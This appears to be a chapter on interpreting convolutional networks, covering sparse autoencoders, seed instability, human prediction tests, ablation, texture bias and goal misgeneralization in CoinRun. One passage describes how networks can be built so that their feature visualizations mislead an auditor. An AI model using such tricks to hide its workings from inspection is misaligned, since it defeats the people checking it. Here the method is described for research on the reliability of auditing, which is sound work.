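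5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the reconstruction cost, ‖x − x̂‖², plus the penalty if there is one.

The penalty influences which directions the autoencoder finds. In the example with three features, A and B together give channel values of 0.5 and 0.87. Rebuilding this vector with separate latents for A and B, each with a value of 1, would incur a penalty of 2λ, while using a single latent pointing halfway between them would incur a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, training may therefore produce one latent for the pair, even though the network stores two features.

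Each latent has a value at every position, and these values form an activation map. The inspector can therefore examine a latent like a channel, using feature visualization and photographs from across its range. The latent's column in W_d shows which channels carry it. The inspector should report how many latents never activate, how many are active at a typical position, and how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction misses. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction and measuring the loss of accuracy shows whether the missing part matters for the task.

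### Curve detectors that no single channel shows

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of GoogLeNet. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many latents as inputs and used a sparsity penalty. Gorton trained them on 5 billion vectors, counting repeats, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. The sampling favoured positions with large activations because most of the others show background.

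The ten known curve detectors in layer 3b each respond most strongly to curves in a particular direction, with gaps between these directions. Gorton repeated the earlier drawn-curve test, this time on the latents. Some latents closely matched the known channels, and others responded to curves in the gaps. The network thus has curve detectors that someone inspecting only single channels would miss.

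Gorton also examined channel 359 in the same layer, which responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. To check whether the third latent was a fault of the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the maximums for the single-curve latents rose. A stronger penalty would tend to lower all three, so the rise supports the view that the channel combines two features.

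Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically whether latents are easier to interpret than channels. From layer 3a onward, GoogLeNet's layers consist of parallel branches with different kernel sizes, and Gorton also used only one branch each in 3a and 3b to save computation. A later autoencoder, trained on all of 3b, showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5 × 5 branch. A single-branch autoencoder therefore misses part of what the layer stores, although the curve detectors Gorton found are still valid.

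### Features in the branches of later layers

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained autoencoders on whole layers, from 4a to 4e. Each had 16 times as many latents as the layer had channels and kept only the 32 largest latents for each input. To reduce the number of latents that never activate, Bozoukov used the same weights, transposed, for encoding and decoding. He trained each autoencoder on about a billion vectors, taken from the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph.

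Bozoukov measured how much of each latent's direction lies in the channels of one branch. In 4b and 4c, latents concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch often responded to animals in a certain part of the image or facing a certain way. In 4d and 4e, they tended to respond to particular species. Colour features in 4d relied heavily on the 1 × 1 branch, which makes sense because recognizing a colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions.

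The evidence consists of selected examples, and some of the branch shares are hard to judge. Bozoukov describes one latent in 4c as specialized because about 40% of its norm (the length of its direction) lies in the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. A latent spread evenly over all channels would have 12.5% of its norm there if the norm is computed from summed weights, or 35% if it is the Euclidean length. By the second measure, 40% is barely more than an even spread.

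### Separating cell structures in images of neurons

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*. They trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 images of neurons grown from the stem cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. The network learned to distinguish healthy neurons from those with three kinds of disease mutation. The images had separate colour channels for cell nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes.

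Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes. Park and colleagues trained autoencoders on the vectors from a late layer with 512 channels, and report that the latents separated such structures. One latent, for example, marked the envelope around the nucleus. More latents than channels differed in activity between healthy and diseased cells.

They measured how the settings affected the reconstruction and the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the latents:

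| Input to the classifier | Average active latents | Variance missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 512 channels | – | – | 90.3% |
| 4,096 latents, penalty 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 latents, penalty 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

Park and colleagues chose the penalty of 3,200 for interpretation, so the latents they describe miss 72% of the variance in the activations. Accuracy barely falls, but separating four classes may need only a small part of what the layer represents. The latents can help form hypotheses about the disease, but a much better reconstruction would be needed to claim that they show everything the network encodes about these cells.

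### Directions that change with the seed

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and its result can depend on them. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same language model and data, but with different seeds, can learn substantially different features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats this instability as a problem for vision models too, in a study that includes the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The instability is a serious objection to treating the directions as the network's own features, because if a second run doesn't find the "nuclear envelope" latent, the first may have found only one of many ways to divide up the activations.

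A convincing description of a latent doesn't prove that the latent matches a feature in the network. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, an angle of less than about 46 degrees. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

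Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones did. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity.

The unstable directions changed between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace, a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. For example, if one run finds the three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another finds directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other run. The cosine is 0.5, so none of them match, although both sets span the same plane.

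Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't prove that all unstable latents in a real network arise this way.

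The number of unstable latents also depends on the type of autoencoder. With a sparsity penalty instead of TopK and about the same number of active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the reconstruction captured 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Gorton used a penalty and Bozoukov used TopK, so Gorton's latents may be more reproducible, though these results come from GPT-2 and may not carry over to GoogLeNet.

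In a control experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents reappeared across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Checking whether latents reappear can therefore reveal a failure that isn't apparent from the descriptions. Anyone using an autoencoder on a convolutional network should train several with different seeds and report how often each important latent returns. Park and colleagues averaged their results over eight seeds, but stable averages don't show that the same latents recur.

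For latents that don't recur, the subspace may be a better unit to study than any single direction in it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit, whether a channel, a direction or a larger group, as a hypothesis.

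## Testing an interpretation before relying on it

Someone who says that a channel detects faces should be able to predict how it will respond to new photographs and how changing it will affect the network's output. These predictions need different tests. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes observation-based methods, which leave the network alone, from intervention-based methods, which alter the network or its inputs and measure the effect. Even if the label is accurate, later layers may not use the channel, and a channel whose removal lowers accuracy may respond to something other than faces.

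Rebuilding a circuit by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves, is a demanding test of both predictions. Few circuits are understood well enough for that, but other tests take less work.

### Asking people to predict activations

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a certain GoogLeNet channel more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. Nine reference images on one side of the screen activated the channel very strongly, and nine on the other side activated it very weakly. The references were ImageNet photographs in some trials and feature visualizations in others. Participants had to work out from the references alone what the channel was supposed to detect.

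Ten participants chose the correct one of two photographs 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographic references. Without any references they were close to chance, so the right answer wasn't obvious from the two photographs alone. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that looked especially clear in published visualizations had no significant advantage over random ones, which suggests that selective publication isn't the main problem.

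Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that an explanation is meant to show how a channel behaves on natural images. But neither the task nor looking at the top patches can show whether a channel responds to a feature or to something that tends to appear with it.

The two photographs also came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, which makes the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried a harder version in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They first used the easy task to test whether larger or newer networks are easier to interpret. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.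 With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and ViT, a transformer, than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic references, scores tended to be lower for the more accurate networks.

The harder version used two ResNet-50 networks and test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, so in a set of 50,000 photographs, 500 would still activate the channel more strongly. This small change caused a steep drop in accuracy when the references were photographs, and people were close to chance when the references were synthetic. Channels that people predicted well in the easy task did not reliably stay predictable in the harder one. These results fit the low correlations that Oikarinen and colleagues found in 2025 when their raters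 judged labels across the whole range of activations.

These results concern single channels, and directions found by a sparse autoencoder might do better. Still, they show that success on extreme images is weak evidence for a label. An inspector can run a small version of the harder task with a colleague's help. The colleague prepares 20 pairs of new photographs, each with one that activates the channel strongly and one that activates it moderately. The inspector writes down which photograph in each pair has the stronger activation before seeing the values. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 channels with paid participants would cost about $25,000.

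### When a feature visualization misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. In one example, they start with an output F that responds to feathers and an output D that responds to doughnuts. They add a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three more units combine these signals:

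B = ReLU(D − 100 × E)

C = ReLU(F − 100 × (1 − E))

A = B + C

The 100 stands for any number large enough to push the unwanted signal below 0.

| Input | F | D | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic image of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

On photographs, A matches the feather output. Feature visualization starts from noise, which the classifier labels synthetic, so gradient ascent on A produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every class output of GoogLeNet, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The drop came from photographs that the classifier wrongly labeled synthetic.

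A second way to make a visualization misleading needs no classifier. It works because synthetic images usually drive a channel far above any value a photograph produces. Geirhos and colleagues added kernels with a bias so negative that their outputs stay at 0 on photographs but determine the image during synthesis. All 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, while the network's accuracy did not change.

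This matters most to an auditor who receives a network from a company that may have something to hide. People who trained the network themselves have little reason to expect such a trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They synthesized an image for each class output, ran it through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

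Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That goes further than their evidence, which covers only the class outputs of one network and one way of synthesizing images. They chose class outputs because it is clear what each should respond to. But people inspecting networks mostly use feature visualization on hidden channels, where it gave Borowski's participants some help.

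A theoretical result explains why the images that activate a kernel most and least can't be enough, in general, to predict its response to other images. For example, a kernel might cover two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and have weights of 1.9 and 0.1. Two white pixels give its highest activation, 2, and two black pixels give its lowest, 0. The same is true of a kernel with weights of 0.1 and 1.9. But if the left pixel is white and the right one is black, the first kernel gives 1.9 and the second gives 0.1.

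An inspector who knows only the extremes can guess that an image's activation is at the midpoint, and the error will never exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Better guarantees require strong knowledge about the function, for example that it is linear with a single input. Knowing that the function changes only slowly can also be enough to tell which extreme is closer.

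The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often visualizations mislead in practice. It also leaves out other evidence, such as the weights or photographs that produce moderate activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining feature visualization with other methods, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about the network.

### Switching off a channel

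To find out whether the network uses a channel, an inspector can ablate it by holding its activation map at a constant value for every image. The map then carries no information about the image, so any change in the network's accuracy shows the effect of losing that information. Unlike occlusion, ablation does not alter the image.

The constant is usually 0. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that using the channel's average activation did more damage than using 0, even though the average is closer to what later layers normally receive. They tested this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An inspector should therefore report which constant they used. Setting a channel's weights and bias to 0 can still leave a nonzero map if the network uses batch normalization, a step that rescales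 each channel and adds a learned offset. Setting the activations themselves after that step is safer.

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to ask whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

If a channel's average activation is 9 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

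Morcos and colleagues then ablated each channel and compared the increase in the network's test loss with the channel's selectivity. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was −0.428, so losing a selective channel tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a small non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing images for them, may be misleading. But they did not measure selectivity for features such as curves or fur, and said it was unclear whether the result would extend to such features.

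Bolei Zhou and David Bau, who had worked on class activation maps and Network Dissection, replied with colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2018). They agreed that a channel's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy hides large losses on single classes. They removed a channel that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. When they removed a channel that responds to waterfalls, accuracy on "waterfall" fell by 50%.

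Both results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over classes. With equally many test images in each of 365 classes, a loss of 23 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Some classes also gain slightly when a channel is removed, which offsets part of the loss. In the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%, yet for more than half of the channels in the last layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. In that network, removing a more selective channel tended to cause a larger loss on the class it affected most.

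The largest of 365 changes will be large partly by chance, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's channels into random mixtures, set one mixture to 0 and rotated the result back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they ablated a real channel. They also removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five channels reduced accuracy on that class by about 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random channels had a negligible effect.

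They then fitted a classifier on three trained copies of the network to predict, from a channel's measured properties, which class would lose the most from its removal. On two unseen copies, it was right for 38% to 39% of channels, compared with well under 1% for a random choice among 365 classes. It did about as well with Network Dissection's concept scores as with class selectivity. These predictions are better evidence that such scores mean something than a matching picture is, although they were wrong for most channels. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all.

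Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation can show only what happens when a trained network loses a channel, not whether the network needed selective channels in the first place. Ablation can also miss a channel's role if other channels do the same job. If two channels detect beds, removing either one may change little, while removing both would ruin the network's ability to recognize bedrooms.

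They instead added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers the average selectivity of all channels. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by more than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, they cut a ResNet-20's selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, while cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by about two points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the ResNet-18 had not moved its selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels.

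So networks can classify images well with channels that are much less selective than the ones they normally learn. This doesn't contradict the bed experiment, because a network that could have learned to work without a bed channel may still rely on one after ordinary training. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training images. When inspecting a trained network, it therefore helps to record the effect of ablation on every class and to ablate similar channels both separately and together.

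Even a large effect on the expected class doesn't show what a channel detects. Hu and colleagues point out that the effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the network responds, since later parts can partly compensate for the loss. They recommend stating in advance which quantities should change and which should stay the same. For example, a drop in bedroom accuracy could mean that the channel detects beds or that it detects pale, crumpled cloth. If it detects beds, ablating it should lower the "bedroom" score on photographs that show a bed but hardly affect photographs of bedrooms in which the bed is out of view. If it detects cloth, ablating it should also affect photographs of curtains and laundry.

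### A checklist for a written inspection

The right-hand column shows how an inspector could fill in the checklist for the bed channel before ablating it. The numbers are examples, not fixed standards.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the channel responds to and what the network uses it for | The channel responds to beds, and the network uses it to recognize bedrooms |
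| Images sampled | Their source, their number and their range of activations | 50 new photographs from each fifth of the activation range, plus 50 of beds chosen without seeing the activations |
| Prediction made in advance | A result that would support the claim and one that would count against it | Accuracy on "bedroom" will fall by at least 10 points; a fall of less than 2 points would count against the claim |
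| Intervention | What the inspector changes, to what value, and what they measure | Set the whole map to 0 and record the scores and accuracy for all 365 classes |
| Control | The same change where the claim predicts little or no effect | Ablate 20 random channels and 20 random mixtures from the same layer |
| Share of the network covered | How many channels the inspector examined, how they chose them and how many failed | One of 256 channels in the layer, chosen because its top photographs looked clear |

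A claim about a whole layer should be tested on a random sample of its channels, including those that look meaningless. If 60 of 84 randomly chosen channels pass the tests, probably between about 61% and 80% of the channels in a large layer would pass. We couldn't make this estimate from channels chosen for their clear pictures, even if they all passed.

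## Why the cost function does not determine the features

The cost function used to train the network with the face channel has no term for faces, and any kernels that produce good class probabilities give a low cost. A feature that the cost function doesn't specify may still be predictable. Suppose a walker only has to end up at sea level. This rule doesn't specify a beach, but someone who knows where she starts and that she always goes straight downhill can work out which beach she will reach.

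"Cost function" can mean a formula, such as cross-entropy, or the value of that formula on a particular set of training images. An experiment that changes the images can show only that the formula does not determine the features. Showing that the cost on a given training set does not determine them either requires keeping the images the same and changing something else.

### Different kernels with the same cost

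Two networks with the same outputs on the training images have the same cross-entropy cost, even if their kernels differ. They may compute the same function in different ways, or they may compute different functions that match on the training images but differ on others. The initial weights, the order of the examples, the architecture and the optimizer determine which of these networks training produces.

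Reordering the channels is the simplest way to get the same function from different weights. If two channels in a layer swap places, along with the weights leading into and out of them, every output stays the same. A layer with 96 channels has 96! possible orders, or about 10¹⁵⁰, all with the same cost. With ReLU, rescaling the weights can also leave the function unchanged. Doubling a channel's incoming weights and bias doubles its activations, because ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z), and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works in place of 2.

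Because of these symmetries, subtracting two networks' weights is not a useful way to compare them, but the symmetries don't by themselves change any feature. After a reordering, a curve detector might be channel 12 instead of channel 379. After a rescaling, its activation map has larger numbers but the same pattern, and its top patches are the same photographs in the same order. The 10¹⁵⁰ orders show only that channel numbers are arbitrary, and predicting the features doesn't require predicting those numbers.

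Mixing channels is more serious, because it changes what single channels respond to, as it did when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer. If two layers have no ReLU between them, the first can output any reversible mixture of its channels as long as the second undoes it. The cost is then the same whether one channel detects cars and another dogs, or both respond to cars and dogs. A ReLU between the layers rules out most such mixtures. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) describes a similar redundancy in transformers, where two sets of weights can change together without affecting the output.

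### Two inputs that both give the label

Different functions can have the same training cost and still classify new images differently. Suppose a network has to tell cats (label +1) from elephants (label −1) and receives only two numbers for each photograph. The first is +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. The second is +1 for fur and −1 for bare, wrinkled skin. In every training photograph, both numbers equal the label.

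The network's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and a positive score means "cat". The cross-entropy cost is then

L = ln(1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂))

Suppose a classifier tells cats from elephants using one weight for the animal's outline and another for its skin texture, and the two features always have the same value in the training images. The cost function then depends only on the sum of the weights, so all pairs that add up to 2 have the same cost. These pairs can still classify a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin differently. If the outline has the larger weight, the classifier labels the picture a cat, and if the skin texture does, it labels the picture an elephant.

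| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training cost | Probability of "cat" for a cat's outline with elephant skin |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 0.12 |

The starting weights determine which of these pairs gradient descent reaches. The gradient is the same for both weights, −1/(1 + e^(w₁ + w₂)), so each step raises both by the same amount and their difference, w₁ − w₂, never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) reaches (1, 1), one that starts at (1, −1) reaches (2, 0), and one that starts at (−1, 1) reaches (0, 2). All three runs have the same cost at every step, so tracking the cost would not distinguish them. Further training would keep lowering the cost, since a larger sum always lowers it, but would not change the difference between the weights.

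The order of the examples can matter too. Suppose the training set also includes close-ups that show only the fur or skin, so x₁ is 0. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 1, one step on an ordinary photograph followed by one on a close-up gives weights of 0.50 and 0.88. In the reverse order, the weights are 0.38 and 0.88, so the network relies less on the outline.

The scale of the inputs has a larger effect. If we triple the second input, fur, its weight's gradient also triples, so w₂ is always three times w₁ when both start from zero. Because the fur input is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the score as the outline, even though both inputs still predict the label perfectly. When the score reaches 2 for a cat, the weights are 0.2 and 0.6, so the outline contributes 0.2 and the fur contributes 1.8.

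A different optimizer changes this ratio. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In this example, both weights move equally and end at 0.5, so the fur contributes only three times as much as the outline.

Weight decay removes the tie, because it amounts to adding a penalty on the squared weights to the cost. The penalty selects a solution by the size of the weights, regardless of what the inputs mean. With the original inputs, (1, 1) has a sum of squares of 2, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) have 4, so the penalty is lowest when both inputs are used equally. With the second input tripled, the weights that reach a score of 2 with the smallest penalty are again 0.2 and 0.6, and the fur dominates as before.

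### When one feature is easier to learn

The scale of an input roughly corresponds, in a deep network, to how clearly the layers represent a property of the image before training, when their weights are random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether this clarity affects which features training strengthens. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, so they could control exactly how well each property predicted the label.

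In the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, colour was the easiest property for a linear classifier to read, followed by shape and then texture. The classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet.

They then trained networks on images in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. When the properties were shape and colour, colour was easy to read from the trained network and shape was much harder. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was even harder to read than before training. With shape and texture, shape was easier to read. Both preferences matched the ranking from the untrained networks. Two matches could happen by chance a quarter of the time, but ResNet-50 gave the same order as AlexNet.

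In these experiments the cost did not favour either property. Hermann and Lampinen also tried a case where one feature was more reliable. They trained a small network without convolutions on lists of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 numbers. The hard feature, in the other 16, required XOR, which checks whether two values differ. No single linear layer can compute XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy feature.

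A tie between the features can't explain this, because someone who had to use only one should choose the hard feature. However, the training set had just 256 examples, so the network might have reached a low training cost without the hard feature by learning the easy one first and then memorizing the exceptions.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) follows up this work by measuring how much of the variation in a network's activations each feature accounts for. Easy features account for more than hard ones, partly because networks learn hard features later and partly because a network can represent a hard feature in more ways, some of which a test for the feature itself can miss. Counting all the input patterns that make up the hard feature did not close the gap when the network trained on both features together. It did close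 the gap when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then accounted for slightly more variation than the easy one.

The order of learning therefore affects the result. Inspection also may not reveal every property that predicts a label, since training can weaken one that the network could have used. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining the untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features it might use. This prediction is based on the architecture, the initial weights and the images, not on the cost function.

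### Texture or shape in photographs

An object's shape and texture usually go together in photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated them with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named one of the two classes, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

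Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same but the training images had changed, so neither the cost formula nor the architecture determines which cue a network uses.

They also showed why a network can do well on ImageNet without using shape. A modified ResNet-50 with receptive fields of only 9 × 9 pixels included the correct class in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on the repainted ones, the figure was 10.0%. This network cannot relate distant parts of an outline, so its architecture excludes some features before training starts.

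*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes many researchers' interpretation of the first result, that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. It points out that style transfer spreads the second class's texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more area than the shape. The texture also carries colours and pieces of outline. Participants in the original study answered by clicking icons that showed each class's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape.

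Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered images. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local parts.

| | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
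|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. But the transformations don't fully separate the cues, because shuffling a 6 × 6 grid creates many new edges and the smoothing filter leaves some texture.

A newer test also finds no strong preference for texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed about which class the textures in the original test came from. The researchers built separate images for shape and texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label among all its classes. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But they chose ten classes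 with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and wanted networks to recognize both kinds, which may have helped balance the score.

The original figure of 22% is therefore poor evidence for a general rule about convolutional networks. But the reassessments are further evidence that the same architecture can learn to use different cues. Burgert's two ResNet-50s had similar accuracy on unaltered images, 95.4% and 93.1%, but without local shape one kept 28% of its accuracy and the other kept 62%. The modern training recipe included stronger regularization, a longer schedule and more ways of altering the training images. Some of these alterations, such as blanking out part of a picture, resemble the shuffling test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer or the schedule.

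Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with the same basic procedure on other kinds of images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, and several networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. Someone trying to predict a network's features should therefore study its training images before its cost function.

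### An agent that learned to go right

A network can rely on the wrong cue without anyone noticing until that cue and the right one stop appearing together. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The networks received the pixels of the screen and learned from a reward of 10 points, given only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward in every level.

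When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened with several training seeds. Further experiments suggested that the agent was moving right rather than heading for the wall at the end.

An agent that behaves this way can still score well. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as a similar baseline. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than this baseline would suggest, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

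Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, but the agent now had to go to the coin to earn the full reward.

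In a second game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there. The reward did not favour colour over shape, but the result fits the preference for colour that Hermann and Lampinen found in image classifiers.

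### Lazy and rich training

The experiments with stylized photographs and moved coins changed the training data. It's also possible to keep the data and the architecture the same and change only a number that multiplies the network's output. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment of this kind from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). A small network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to imitate another network with only three. Each input is a pair of numbers, so each hidden unit's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow on a flat map. The output is

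f(x) = (α/200) · Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ is the arrow for unit i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight and α is the multiplier.

With α = 0.1, the arrows grew during training and gathered around the directions of the three units in the network being imitated. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the cost still fell. Researchers call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". Inspecting the rich network would reveal three clear groups of features, while the features in the lazy network would still point in almost their original random directions.

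The multiplier α changes how far the weights have to move. To raise the output by 3, the average over the hidden units has to rise by 30 when α is 0.1, but by only 0.1 when α is 30. When α is 30, tiny changes in 200 units are enough, and no unit has to turn toward a useful direction. The initial scale of the weights can have the same effect, so a seemingly minor setting can determine whether a network learns new features at all.

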